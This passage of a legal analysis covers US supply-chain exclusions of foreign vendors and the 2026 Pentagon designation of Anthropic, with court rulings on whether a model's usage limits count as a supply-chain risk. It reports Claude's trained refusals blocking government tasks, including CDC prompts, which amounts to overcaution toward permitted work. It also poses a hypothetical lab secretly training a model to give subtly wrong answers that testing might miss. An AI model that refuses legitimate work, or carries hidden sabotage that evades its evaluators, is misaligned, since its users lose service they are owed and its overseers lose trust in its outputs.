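Congress took much longer to act against Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment. The House intelligence committee began its investigation in 2011, starting with these two because they were the largest Chinese-owned firms trying to sell critical network equipment in the United States. A year later it concluded that neither could be "trusted to be free of foreign state influence". The committee made no explicit finding of wrongdoing, according to *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. v. United States of America* (Mazzant, 2020), a Texas federal judge's ruling on Huawei's challenge to section 889.

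Some of the later evidence was about what the companies had done. Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA and the National Security Agency, said in 2013 that Huawei had shared "intimate and extensive knowledge" of foreign telecommunications systems with the Chinese state. In 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to conspiring to ship American goods illegally to Iran and paid a penalty of about $892 million. But much of the record was about what China might do through the companies. In 2015, for example, the FBI warned that as Huawei's equipment spread through American networks, the Chinese government's potential access to business communications was growing "dramatically".

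The result was section 889, which Congress passed in August 2018. The law barred agencies from buying the equipment, from hiring contractors that used it, and from letting federal grants and loans pay for it. The last restriction mattered to Huawei because the company supplied 85 American telephone and wireless carriers, some of which might want federal money for their networks.

Huawei challenged section 889 in court in 2019, and Judge Mazzant ruled against the company in February 2020. He relied heavily on the Kaspersky decision, even though section 889 goes further than the law in that case by refusing contracts to companies that merely use Huawei's equipment. He reasoned that Huawei could still sell to every other company and individual in the country. He conceded that firms hoping for federal contracts might avoid its products, but he considered this an indirect effect that did not make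 the law a ban on Huawei's line of business. He rejected the due process claim on similar grounds, saying that Congress may pass laws that incidentally disrupt private contracts.

Of the earlier rulings, this one would most help a government trying to pressure a vendor through its customers. But it was of limited use to the Defense Department in 2026, because Mazzant was deferring to Congress, which had written the restriction on contractors into the law.

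Huawei also cited senators' remarks about it. One had said that the only fitting punishment was "the death penalty", meaning putting the company out of business in the United States. Mazzant called such remarks concerning but held that a few legislators could not speak for Congress as a whole. That reasoning is harder to apply when a single official makes both the decision and the hostile remarks.

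Huawei proposed that Congress instead ban only equipment that failed to meet design standards or pass independent security tests. The House committee had considered testing in 2012 and feared that it would create a false sense of security. Mazzant found that Huawei had offered no evidence that testing methods had improved since then.

Huawei's stronger objection was that it had no way to escape the ban. It argued in its complaint that section 889 would still apply even if officials definitively found that the company had no connection to the Chinese government. Mazzant answered that the ban was not permanent, because Congress reexamines the defense act every year and the Director of National Intelligence can grant waivers. The first half of this answer is weak, because although Congress passes a new defense act each year, section 889 stays in force unless Congress repeals it.

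ZTE did change its conduct, but in response to a different sanction. In April 2018 the Commerce Department cut the company off from American suppliers for violating its settlement over Iran. President Trump then rescued it, a decision that Lawfare's *Huawei Technologies v. U.S.* describes as controversial. The Commerce Department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE accepted a $1 billion penalty and replaced its board. A month later Congress named ZTE in section 889 anyway. The penalty and the new board could settle a case about illegal exports, but Congress named ZTE because it was a Chinese company, and neither measure changed that.

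### The military-company label: Xiaomi, Luokung and DJI

The government had more trouble in court when the Defense Department, rather than Congress, had picked the company. A 1998 law required the Department to list "Communist Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, but the Department published nothing until June 2020. That November, President Trump barred Americans from investing in the listed companies, so at this stage the label threatened a company's access to investors more than its government contracts.

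On January 14, 2021, the Department of Defense added Xiaomi, the world's third-largest smartphone maker, to its list of "Communist Chinese military companies" without explanation. During the lawsuit that followed, it produced a two-page memo that misquoted the statute. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), the memo relied on two facts: Xiaomi was investing heavily in 5G and AI, which have military uses, and its founder, Lei Jun, had received a Chinese award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". More than 500 entrepreneurs had won that award since 2004, including the heads of an infant formula company and a chili sauce maker.

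In March 2021 the court temporarily blocked Xiaomi's designation. The law covered companies "affiliated with" the Chinese military or a government ministry, which the Department took to include companies that shared a common purpose with them. The judge read the phrase as requiring effective control or common ownership, and found neither in Xiaomi's case. He also found the evidence insufficient, even under the deferential standard that courts apply to national security decisions. If investing in 5G and AI were enough, he wrote, the Department could label any Chinese company whose technology had a military use, and apparently even American technology companies with Chinese subsidiaries.

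Much of the damage came before the investment ban was due to start. By mid-February Xiaomi's share price had fallen 9.5 percent, cutting its market value by about $10 billion, while the shares of similar companies rose. A major European customer called off a planned partnership, and two other large customers told Xiaomi they would have to focus on other brands. In May the Department agreed to take Xiaomi off the list, without Xiaomi having given up 5G, AI or anything else.

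In *Luokung Technology Corp. v. Department of Defense* (2021), the same judge blocked the designation of Luokung, a Chinese company that sells location services and data processing. The law firm Willkie (2021) reported that the Department had at first listed the company as "Luokong" and had to issue a correction.

By then Congress had created the section 1260H list, whose broader criteria include contributing to China's defense industry. The Department added DJI, the Chinese drone maker, in October 2022, according to Caixin's *U.S. Appeals Court Orders Review of Pentagon's DJI Designation* (2026). DJI sued in 2024. In September 2025 Judge Friedman of the district court upheld the designation but rejected the Department's claims that the Chinese state or military owned or controlled the company. He based his ruling on a technology status that the Chinese government had granted DJI and on the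 military uses of its products, DroneDJ (2025) reported.

DJI objected that Volkswagen's Chinese business and Nokia Bell had similar ties to the government but were not on the list. Friedman held that the Department could list one such company and leave out another. This makes it hard for a company to know what would keep it off the list, since its competitors may do the same things without being listed. The law firm White & Case, which advises companies on such cases, was more hopeful. Its *Court upholds Department of Defense designation of DJI* calls the ruling a "practical roadmap" for companies that want to reduce the risk of designation.

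On August 14, 2026, the D.C. Circuit partly reversed Friedman's ruling (McNabb, 2026, *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*). The court held that Friedman should not have relied only on the unclassified record to conclude that DJI contributes to China's defense industry, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*. It noted that the Secretary had never publicly explained why he believed this, and it sent the case back. DJI called the decision a significant step, but the company may still remain on the list. If the classified record supports the designation, DJI could lose on evidence it has never seen. In a separate case brought by Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, the same court held that companies are entitled to due process before a designation becomes final, according to *James Tysse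 Named Litigator of the Week by The American Lawyer* (2026), an announcement by Akin, Hesai's law firm.

The list is meant to affect more than the Department's own buying. Congress created it partly to warn others away from the companies on it, as a judge observed in *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), where he compared the label to "a scarlet letter". The Kaspersky opinion, by contrast, treated the government as an ordinary customer choosing another shop.

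### Acronis and the first public FASCSA order

The government announced no exclusion or removal order under FASCSA for almost seven years after Congress passed it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the first in September 2025, against Acronis AG, a Swiss-based cybersecurity company. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), from the law firm Covington, and Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) both confirm that it was the first public order of its kind and date it to September 15, while the National Law Review puts publication on September 18. Mayer Brown adds that the order lists an "active date" of July 11, two months before it appeared on the government's contracting website.

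The order applies to Acronis and its subsidiaries and affiliates. Contractors may not supply the company's products to the intelligence agencies or use them on new contracts for those agencies. The same restrictions apply to contracts involving systems that handle sensitive compartmented information, an especially restricted category of intelligence. Agencies must also remove the products from those systems.

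On September 18, the General Services Administration (GSA) told companies holding its schedule contracts, which agencies across the government use to buy common products, that it would apply the order to those contracts too. The Director of National Intelligence cannot issue orders for civilian agencies, but Inside Government Contracts points out that the rules don't explicitly stop an agency from adopting another agency's order. An order with a narrow legal scope can therefore apply much more widely if the GSA, the government's central buyer, adopts it.

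The order gives no reason for excluding Acronis, according to the National Law Review. The public therefore can't tell whether the problem was the company's ownership, a flaw in its software, its staff or something it had done, and other vendors can't learn from the case what to avoid. Acronis presumably knows more from the council's notice, which may also have included steps for getting the recommendation withdrawn.

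Mayer Brown expected the order to set a precedent for more frequent use of FASCSA. Less than six months later, the Defense Department used the act's other exclusion power, Section 4713, on Anthropic.

### Whether a change of policy could have saved them

| Vendor | Based in | Main ground for exclusion or listing | What might have removed the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | Russia | Exposure to Russian law and intelligence services | Possibly leaving Russia, which Congress did not offer as a way out |
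| Huawei and ZTE | China | Chinese state influence, with some evidence of past conduct | Nothing specified in section 889 |
| Xiaomi | China | Alleged affiliation with the Chinese military or state | Possibly giving up 5G and AI, at the cost of its business |
| Luokung | China | Alleged affiliation with the Chinese military or state | Unclear |
| DJI | China | Alleged contribution to China's defense industry | Possibly giving up its government technology status, though its drones would still have military uses |
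| Acronis | Switzerland | Not published | Unknown |

All of these vendors were foreign. Where the government gave a reason for excluding one, it was mostly concerned with which state could give the company orders or benefit from its technology. Conduct also mattered, most clearly in the case of ZTE's crimes, but the government did not need to prove misconduct to exclude a vendor. A company excluded for its ties to a state has little to bargain with. Even if Kaspersky had rewritten all of its customer contracts, Russian intelligence would still have had the power to demand its help.

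In designating Anthropic, the Defense Department objected to two contract terms rather than to foreign control. Anthropic could have deleted those terms at any time, and Hegseth had told the company exactly what to accept and by when. Exclusion could therefore work as leverage on Anthropic in a way that it could not on Kaspersky or Huawei. The government had not offered those vendors a comparable deal, so their cases are poor evidence on whether an AI lab will give in.

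A way out may also make an exclusion easier to defend in court. In the Kaspersky opinion, Tatel listed features that make a burden look less like punishment, and one is that the affected party can end it by taking corrective action. By that standard, an exclusion that a lab can lift by accepting a new clause looks less like punishment than a permanent ban, even though it is much better suited to making the lab accept the clause. The rule against bills of attainder restrains Congress, so it would not have decided Anthropic's case, but a government lawyer could borrow the reasoning.

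Anthropic has said that the government had never before publicly designated an American company as a supply-chain risk. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) also calls the use of Section 4713 against "an American technology company" unprecedented. Kaspersky Lab similarly called its exclusion "unprecedented" when it sued over the 2017 directive.

The claim still holds for these cases, with two qualifications. First, some of the companies covered by earlier bans were legally American. Kaspersky Lab, Inc. is a Massachusetts corporation and Huawei Technologies USA a Texas one, and both were plaintiffs in the lawsuits. But Congress banned their products because the companies were controlled from Moscow and Shenzhen, so they are not counterexamples. Second, the word "publicly" is needed because Section 3252 lets officials limit what they disclose about an exclusion. If the Department had quietly used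 it on an American supplier before 2026, outsiders might never have found out.

Anthropic's case stands out more for the government's stated reason than for the company's nationality. In the earlier cases with a published reason, officials never excluded a vendor because it wanted to limit what the government could do with its product. Anthropic was the first American company targeted under these laws, but that is less remarkable because the government has hardly ever used them in public.

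## Does a supply-chain risk require hostile intent?

Unlike the earlier vendors' lawsuits, Anthropic's required a court to decide whether a supplier that openly limits the use of its product can be a supply-chain risk. The answer depends on Congress's definition of the term, which is worded differently in Section 3252 and Section 4713.

### The two definitions

Most of the wording is the same, so the drafters of the 2018 act almost certainly started from the older text and changed it.

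| Part of the definition | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| At what stage | From design to maintenance | From design to disposal and retirement |
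| To what | A covered system | A covered article |
| With what result | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the article or the information on it |

An adversary is someone working against the United States. Congress did not define the word in Section 3252, but the Defense Department came close in 2012, when its instructions for the earlier version of the law described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted those instructions in her August ruling. An American company could in theory be one of the "other hostile elements" and so count as an adversary. But the word does seem to require hostility, unlike "any person".

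The verbs differ too. Subverting or degrading a system harms it, but "manipulate" can describe what a pilot does to an aircraft's controls or what a swindler does to a victim. Much of the argument in the D.C. Circuit was about which sense Congress meant.

Under both statutes, officials need to find only a risk that someone "may" do one of these things, not evidence that anyone has.

### The memorandum of March 2

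Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, argued for the designation in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law, and that this met the definition in Section 3252. Under this theory, the contract terms themselves were the risk, even if nobody expected Anthropic to tamper with anything.

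Michael also gave a more conventional reason, which was that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The model might also "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data, or contain hidden biases or backdoors.

Michael then explained why Anthropic's risk level had risen from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an unacceptable threat. Anthropic had insisted on its terms and then, by his account, asked for a role in approving operations. Next, it used the talks for publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, its leaders questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. None of these developments concerned the software. Michael's explanation implies that a lab with an identical model and a more accommodating negotiator would have posed a manageable risk.

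The last item was the Anthropic executive's remark to a software supplier. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court mentioned press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense software company, about the use of Claude on January 3, when US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Lin found nothing in the record showing whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop Claude's use.

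The D.C. Circuit treated the episode as a dispute over what Anthropic's contract terms allowed. But Michael had written that the terms "clearly permitted" the use, and Anthropic had told the Department it did not object, so the two sides had apparently settled any such dispute in the Department's favor.

### What Anthropic can do to a model it has delivered

Anthropic answered the technical claims with a declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. Lin treated his account of Anthropic's lack of access as unrebutted. Anthropic hands a finished model to the Department or a prime contractor and has no further role in the deployment.

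Ramasamy also said that a deployed model cannot degrade or change on its own. That rules out "drift" as Michael described it, at least for a version already in use. Anthropic also cannot patch Claude the way companies patch ordinary software. To change the model's behavior, it has to train a new model, and the Department then has to replace the old one.

The Department and its cloud providers test new versions of Anthropic's model by giving them prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing their answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic responds to feedback but neither runs nor supervises the tests. The Department also audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or accidental intrusions, and it did not tell the court that it had found any.

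This evidence is about models running on national security systems. It is less reassuring for a contractor that uses the ordinary commercial version of Claude, whose safeguards can sometimes intervene while a customer is working. The Department wanted to end contractors' use of Claude as well as its own, but Michael's memorandum did not assess these arrangements separately, as a complete assessment would have.

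Testing also has limits, because testers can try only a sample of the prompts a model will receive. A model may pass and still fail on an unusual request. A developer could in theory train a model to misbehave only when a rare cue appears. Lin accepted that language models can depart from their developers' goals or repeat mistaken judgments from their training data, and that these risks grow when a model acts with little supervision.

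In May, two of the three appeals judges focused on this uncertainty. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to forget about a real-time kill switch, because the Department would still worry that the model was unpredictable. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported his remark and noted that AI models in general are opaque. Unpredictability is therefore a poor reason to single out Anthropic. A replacement model from another lab would also be a black box, as the government had effectively conceded in California.

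The government needed some reason to think that Anthropic was more likely than its competitors to exploit the opacity. At the same hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

Bot Mutiny's best technical point concerns future versions of Claude. Anthropic decides how to train them, and Bot Mutiny quotes the D.C. Circuit's statement that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Lin had observed that the Department controls when it deploys a new version. The Department can protect itself from a hidden change by refusing an update, but it is then left with an aging model while other armed forces get better ones. This is a good reason to care who the supplier is, but weaker evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything.

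### Lin's reading of Section 3252

Lin concluded from the statute's text that Congress was targeting "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms", reasoning that people who sabotage or subvert a system usually hide what they are doing. She found the same concern in a 2010 Senate committee report, which warned of suppliers introducing counterfeit or malicious code. A legal analysis in Lawfare also argued that Congress designed Section 3252 to address threats from foreign adversaries.

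The government replied that Anthropic's hostile public statements and its question about the military operation showed that the company might "poison" its models if it could not get its way in the negotiations. Lin saw no evidence connecting open disagreement with secret sabotage. The talks had been cordial for months, and many defense technology vendors could slip an unwanted function into an update. Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly defended its refusal. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary whenever it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

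She also reasoned that, under the government's reading, officials could designate any supplier they found arrogant or hard to trust and so avoid the protections that contractors have in debarment. Congress's requirement that an exclusion be "necessary" would then mean very little.

The government's behavior made its fear less believable. In April 2026, a month after the designation, Anthropic announced a project to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. News outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying it, and Amodei held talks with White House officials about working together. Officials may have thought that using a distrusted company's model to find software flaws was safer than relying on it in combat, but the government gave Lin no evidence for that distinction.

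One weakness in Lin's reading is that real saboteurs do not announce themselves, so officials have to predict covert acts from whatever they can observe. Courts normally defer to such predictions. In January 2026 Amodei had publicly called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies", and an official could reasonably wonder what Anthropic's staff would do if they believed the military had crossed that line. But the same suspicion would apply to any supplier whose employees have strong convictions, and the government offered little evidence beyond the convictions themselves. Lin said she would find no basis for the designation even with maximum deference.

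Her discussion of alternatives was less convincing. She suggested that ordinary rules already deal with risky subcontractors, and cited one that stops contractors from hiring debarred companies. But that rule exempts off-the-shelf products, the same gap Tatel pointed out in the Kaspersky case, so the Department was right to doubt that ordinary rules would cover all of its contractors' use of Anthropic's products. The gap helps the Department show that an exclusion was necessary, but not that Anthropic is an adversary.

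### The D.C. Circuit majority's reading of Section 4713

The D.C. Circuit decided case No. 26-1049 on September 25, 2026, with Katsas writing for himself and Rao. According to Bot Mutiny, they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The government had also insisted in a filing that the two designations were "distinct agency actions" (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). So the courts reached opposite results without disagreeing about what Section 3252 means.

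Katsas's argument ran roughly as follows:

1. The threat can come from "any person", so the supplier does not have to be an adversary.
2. To "manipulate" a product is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, whatever the motive.
3. To "deny" a function is "to decline to grant or allow" it.
4. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks, and they had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.
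5. Anthropic therefore manipulates Claude in a way that can deny the Department some of its functions.

Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions". But he wrote, in a passage that CCIA quotes, that the definition depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in the case, accused the court of turning a protection against foreign espionage into a tool for coercing contractors.

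The text supports Katsas more than his critics tend to admit. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, and it would have needed the word less if every item already required malice. It added "extract data", which someone can do without ill will. It also replaced "adversary", "subvert" and "degrade" with broader terms. Those changes are hard to explain if Congress wanted the two definitions to cover the same conduct.

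There is also a practical case for the majority. If a system refuses an order during a mission, the developer's good intentions don't help the commander. Thayer put the military's position fairly when he said that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". A supplier that has set two limits on use may also set a third. Katsas held that the Secretary could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every prime contractor.

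All of this justifies choosing another supplier, which the Department was always free to do. It is less clear that Congress wanted officials to treat every unreliable or stubborn supplier as a supply-chain risk. A supplier can also let the military down by going bankrupt, missing deadlines or raising its prices, and procurement law has other remedies for those problems.

The majority's definition is also so broad that it covers ordinary engineering. Congress used "manipulate" twice in the sentence, once for what a person does to a product and once for the result. If both uses have the dictionary meaning, a supply-chain risk includes the risk that someone will skillfully control a product's design so as to skillfully control how it works, which every competent software company does. "Sabotage" would then add almost nothing to the list, because a saboteur also controls how a product works.

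The definition was the part of the statute that judges could most easily have enforced themselves. A defender of the ruling could answer that even when the definition is met, the agency head must still make the findings about necessity and milder measures. But courts defer heavily to the executive on those findings, as this court did.

When Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, its main statutory argument was that a supply-chain risk requires hostile intent. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), claims that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even when there is no evidence of hostility or bad motive. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own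 words in the legislative history point to different threats. He concedes that legislative history cannot settle a case by itself.

The ruling has a factual problem as well. The restrictions that had stopped government tasks came from Claude's training, whereas the two limits Hegseth wanted removed were contract terms. If trained refusals were the danger, signing an "all lawful uses" clause would not have removed them, although it might have obliged Anthropic to supply a version of Claude without them. When Katsas addressed Anthropic's free-speech claim, he attributed the exclusion to the company's refusal to accept that clause.

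### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson used the same rules of interpretation as the majority and reached the opposite conclusion. One rule is that a general word at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it. Henderson thought that "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" gave "manipulate" a narrower, more sinister meaning. She also read the legislative history as showing a concern with "nefarious actors". In a passage quoted by CCIA, she concluded that Congress was targeting "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

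She then argued that, under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Department considers unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Whoever replaced Anthropic would likewise have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk becoming a national security threat. If she is right, a lab's refusal to change its terms can itself be legal grounds for designating it. A Secretary could then threaten designation during a negotiation and, if the lab still refused, cite that refusal as the risk.

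Part of the majority's reasoning does not address Henderson's argument. An engineer who secretly disables a weapon because he thinks the war is unjust is plainly a saboteur, even if his motive is noble. Katsas's distinction between what a supplier does and why covers this engineer, but so does Henderson's reading, because he acted deliberately and by stealth. Katsas rejected a requirement of secrecy as well as one of bad motive. But secrecy is part of what a supplier does, so his distinction does not rebut Henderson on that point.

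Her reading also does not require the supplier to be guilty. The expert who told Congress that Kaspersky could give Russia access without "willful complicity" was describing a danger from Russian intelligence. A foreign spy who exploits an innocent company's software is acting by deception, and an agency could exclude the software for that reason.

The best reply to Henderson is about data extraction. An app might send its users' locations to its maker and say so in its terms. The maker deceives nobody, so on her reading an agency might be unable to exclude the app under Section 4713. But Congress added data extraction in 2018, and it would be strange if a vendor could escape the law by disclosing the practice. Henderson could answer that an agency is free not to buy the app and can write a ban into its own contracts. That is true, but those steps are slower, and much of what Congress provided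 was a way to act quickly across many contractors.

On balance, Henderson's reading makes better sense of the whole sentence, because it does not make the earlier items in the list redundant or treat product design as a security threat. But this is not an easy case, because of the changes Congress made in 2018. If Congress had kept the word "subvert", the majority's reading would have been much harder to defend.

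### Three examples

**A disclosed usage limit.** A lab licenses a model to the Department under a contract that forbids using it to attack targets without human approval. The model will still comply if a user requests such an attack, and the lab cannot see users' requests. By forbidding this use, the lab has "denied" something in Katsas's sense. It is harder to say what the lab has manipulated, since the software is the same with or without the clause. A court could reply that the lab controls the model's operation through the contract.

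Henderson believed that the majority's reading reached this far if the supplier was willing and able to enforce its terms. Much would then depend on what "able" means. A lab that can only sue afterward cannot stop a mission, but one that runs the model on its own servers can suspend the account, so where the model runs could matter more than how the limit is worded. If the ability to sue is enough, common license terms, such as a cap on the number of users, would also meet the definition. Lin and Henderson would exclude all of these cases because the supplier has hidden nothing.

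In this example, the lab trains the same restriction into the model and tells the Department so. The majority's reading fits this example best, because the lab has designed the model to decline a task. The military's concern about reliability is also strongest here, since a commander can break a contract term and argue about the consequences later, but cannot do that when the model refuses to answer.

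The example also shows how broad the definition is. Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological weapons, and under the dictionary meaning, that training is manipulation that denies a function. Presumably no Secretary would find it necessary to exclude Claude for that reason, but only the Secretary's judgment about necessity, and a court's deferential review of it, would prevent the exclusion. A future Secretary who disliked some other trait of a model, such as how it discusses politics, could invoke the same definition.

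Some refusals are also accidental. The commercial version of Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but nothing suggested that Anthropic had meant to obstruct the agency. Anthropic had trained the model for the general public, and the agency's work looked like something the public should not be doing. The majority apparently counted refusals like these, but Henderson's reading would exclude them. The agency would then deal with them by adapting the product, as Anthropic and the agency's suppliers did.

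Suppose the lab delivers a new version that it has secretly trained to give slightly wrong answers whenever the model recognizes surveillance of Americans. All three judges' readings cover this, even if the lab sincerely believes the surveillance is wrong. The lab has manipulated the design, used deception to do it, and committed the kind of covert act that Lin had in mind.

Tests that imitate real tasks would probably expose a flat refusal, but they could easily miss an error that looks like an ordinary mistake, so officials might not discover it in time. They would therefore have to act on other signs, such as an insider's warning or a mismatch between the lab's description of its training and the model's behavior. Lin found no such evidence against Anthropic.

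The readings also lead to different results if the change is innocent. A lab might make its next model more cautious, without thinking of the military, and forget to mention it, so soldiers discover the change when the model stops helping them. The majority's reading would let the Department act on the risk of this happening. Henderson's probably would not, since nobody intended to deceive, although the harm to the soldiers is the same. The broader reading protects the Department better in this case, but a contract term requiring labs to disclose every change in how they train a model could provide much of that protection. If a lab then failed to disclose a change, officials would have some evidence of the concealment that Henderson was looking for.

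## Notice, a chance to answer, and claims of urgency

Anthropic first saw Michael's memorandum after it had sued. By then the Department had ordered Claude off its systems, partly because of technical claims that the company could have answered within days. A contractor accused of fraud normally gets the accusation in writing and a month to reply. Lin agreed with Anthropic that the Constitution entitled it to similar notice and time to reply, but the D.C. Circuit did not.

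### What a contractor gets in a debarment

Subpart 9.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main procurement rulebook, sets out the debarment procedure. The agency notifies the company of the proposed debarment, with enough detail for the company to know what conduct is at issue. The company then has 30 days to submit information and argument, in writing or in person.

If the case does not rest on a conviction or civil judgment, and the company raises a genuine dispute about an important fact, the agency has to hold a fact-finding proceeding. The company can bring a lawyer, present its own witnesses and confront the agency's. The agency must show that its version of the facts is more likely true than not. Even if it does, the official in charge should consider whether the company has dealt with the problem, for example by firing the people responsible.

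Agencies generally stop giving a company new contracts as soon as they propose to debar it, before it has had a chance to respond. They can also suspend a company immediately, on less evidence, and hear its answer afterward. But a suspension normally lapses after 12 months, or 18 with an extension, unless the government starts legal proceedings. Ordinary procurement law therefore lets officials act first in an emergency, but limits how long they can exclude a company without proving their case.

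Neither of Anthropic's designations had an end date. In TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), four technology industry groups argued that the Department had followed neither Section 4713's procedure nor the one required "to effectively debar a company". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said Congress likely left the debarment procedure out of Section 3252 because it expected the targets to be mostly hostile foreigners, who often have no right to due process under the US Constitution.

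### What the Constitution adds

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away a person's or company's liberty or property without due process of law. Nobody has a right to a government contract, so an excluded supplier first has to identify some other liberty or property it has lost.

Lin used the "stigma-plus" doctrine, which requires the company to show that the government damaged its reputation and also took away some legal right. In the leading Supreme Court case, from 1971, a law let officials post the names of "excessive" drinkers in public, which was the stigma, and barred others from selling them liquor, which was the "plus". For a contractor, the "plus" is usually losing the right to be considered for government work on the same terms as everyone else.

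Once a company has shown a protected interest, the court decides how much process it was due. The test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. A judge weighs three things:

1. How much the company stands to lose.
2. How likely the government's procedure was to produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would have helped.
3. What the government needs, including the burden that those safeguards would put on it.

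The government's interest can weigh very heavily when national security is at stake. In the Anthropic dispute, the risk of error matters most, because the value of a chance to reply depends on whether there was a mistake to correct.

### Terrorist lists, wind farms and laser sensors

Courts worked out most of the rules for secret or urgent national security decisions in cases about suspected terrorists. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit reviewed the State Department's designation of the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, as a foreign terrorist organization. The court found that the designation complied with the statute but violated due process. Before making such a designation, the government had to notify the group, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond at least in writing. The government could withhold classified evidence.

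The government can skip advance notice if it has a concrete reason. In a 2010 case about a related group, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, the same court described this as an "adequate showing" that earlier notice would harm security or foreign policy. The standard example is freezing a suspected terrorist group's bank accounts, since a warning would give the group time to move the money.

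*Ralls* (2014) extended these protections to business. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought several wind farm projects in Oregon, some near restricted Navy airspace. President Obama ordered it to sell them on national security grounds. Ralls had been able to present its side to the committee of officials that reviewed the purchase, but did not know the committee's concerns. The D.C. Circuit held that this was not enough, because a company must see the unclassified evidence to rebut the government's factual premises. This part of the ruling is the most useful to Anthropic, which had also talked to officials for months without hearing the security case against it.

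On August 18, 2026, the D.C. Circuit applied the same rules to a supplier blacklist. The Defense Department had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on the section 1260H list in January 2024. It removed the company that October and later relisted it, and a district judge upheld the listing in July 2025, according to *禾赛、大疆诉美涉军企业清单案迎来新进展* (肖, 2026). All three appeals judges ruled for Hesai. The Department had given the company no advance notice, no unclassified evidence and no meaningful chance to respond, according to the Chinese news report *一审判决被推翻！禾赛科技告赢美国国防部* (观察者网, 2026).

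The court in *Hesai* settled two points that matter for AI labs. First, under the stigma-plus test, being called a Chinese military company was the stigma, and automatic ineligibility for some contracts and federal financing was the "plus". Second, the court rejected the government's argument that the error was harmless. A court cannot assume that a company's response would have made no difference if the government never gave it a chance to respond.

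Hesai's victory was limited because the judges, citing national security and foreign policy, left the 2024 listing in place while the Department reconsidered. The Department must share its unclassified evidence and give Hesai a chance to respond, but it can then list the company again.

### Lin's ruling: no notice and no emergency

In March, Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions, finding that the lack of notice "likely violated" Anthropic's due process rights (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*). Her August decision, issued nine days after *Hesai*, relied heavily on that case and made her March conclusion final.

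Stigma was easy to find because the Department had officially called Anthropic an adversary of the United States, and the President had said the company was putting American lives at risk. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked the actions by then. Her answer is incomplete, since she had no power over the Section 4713 designation, which remained in force throughout. But she also considered what the label meant, regardless of sales, and the government had little response to that.

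Anthropic had also lost its right to compete for federal work. The government argued that the company had not been shut out everywhere, because some agencies had been slow to comply. Lin looked instead at what the orders required, and many agencies had moved quickly anyway. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

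She then considered whether Anthropic had received useful warning. When Hegseth threatened it with designation on February 24, he said nothing about its models being unsafe, insecure or open to compromise. Anthropic knew what it had to sign to avoid the designation, but not what security problem the Department would cite. Neither Trump's post nor Hegseth's offered a way to appeal. The Section 3252 letter took effect immediately and allowed 30 days for an appeal, but did not include the documents it was based on.

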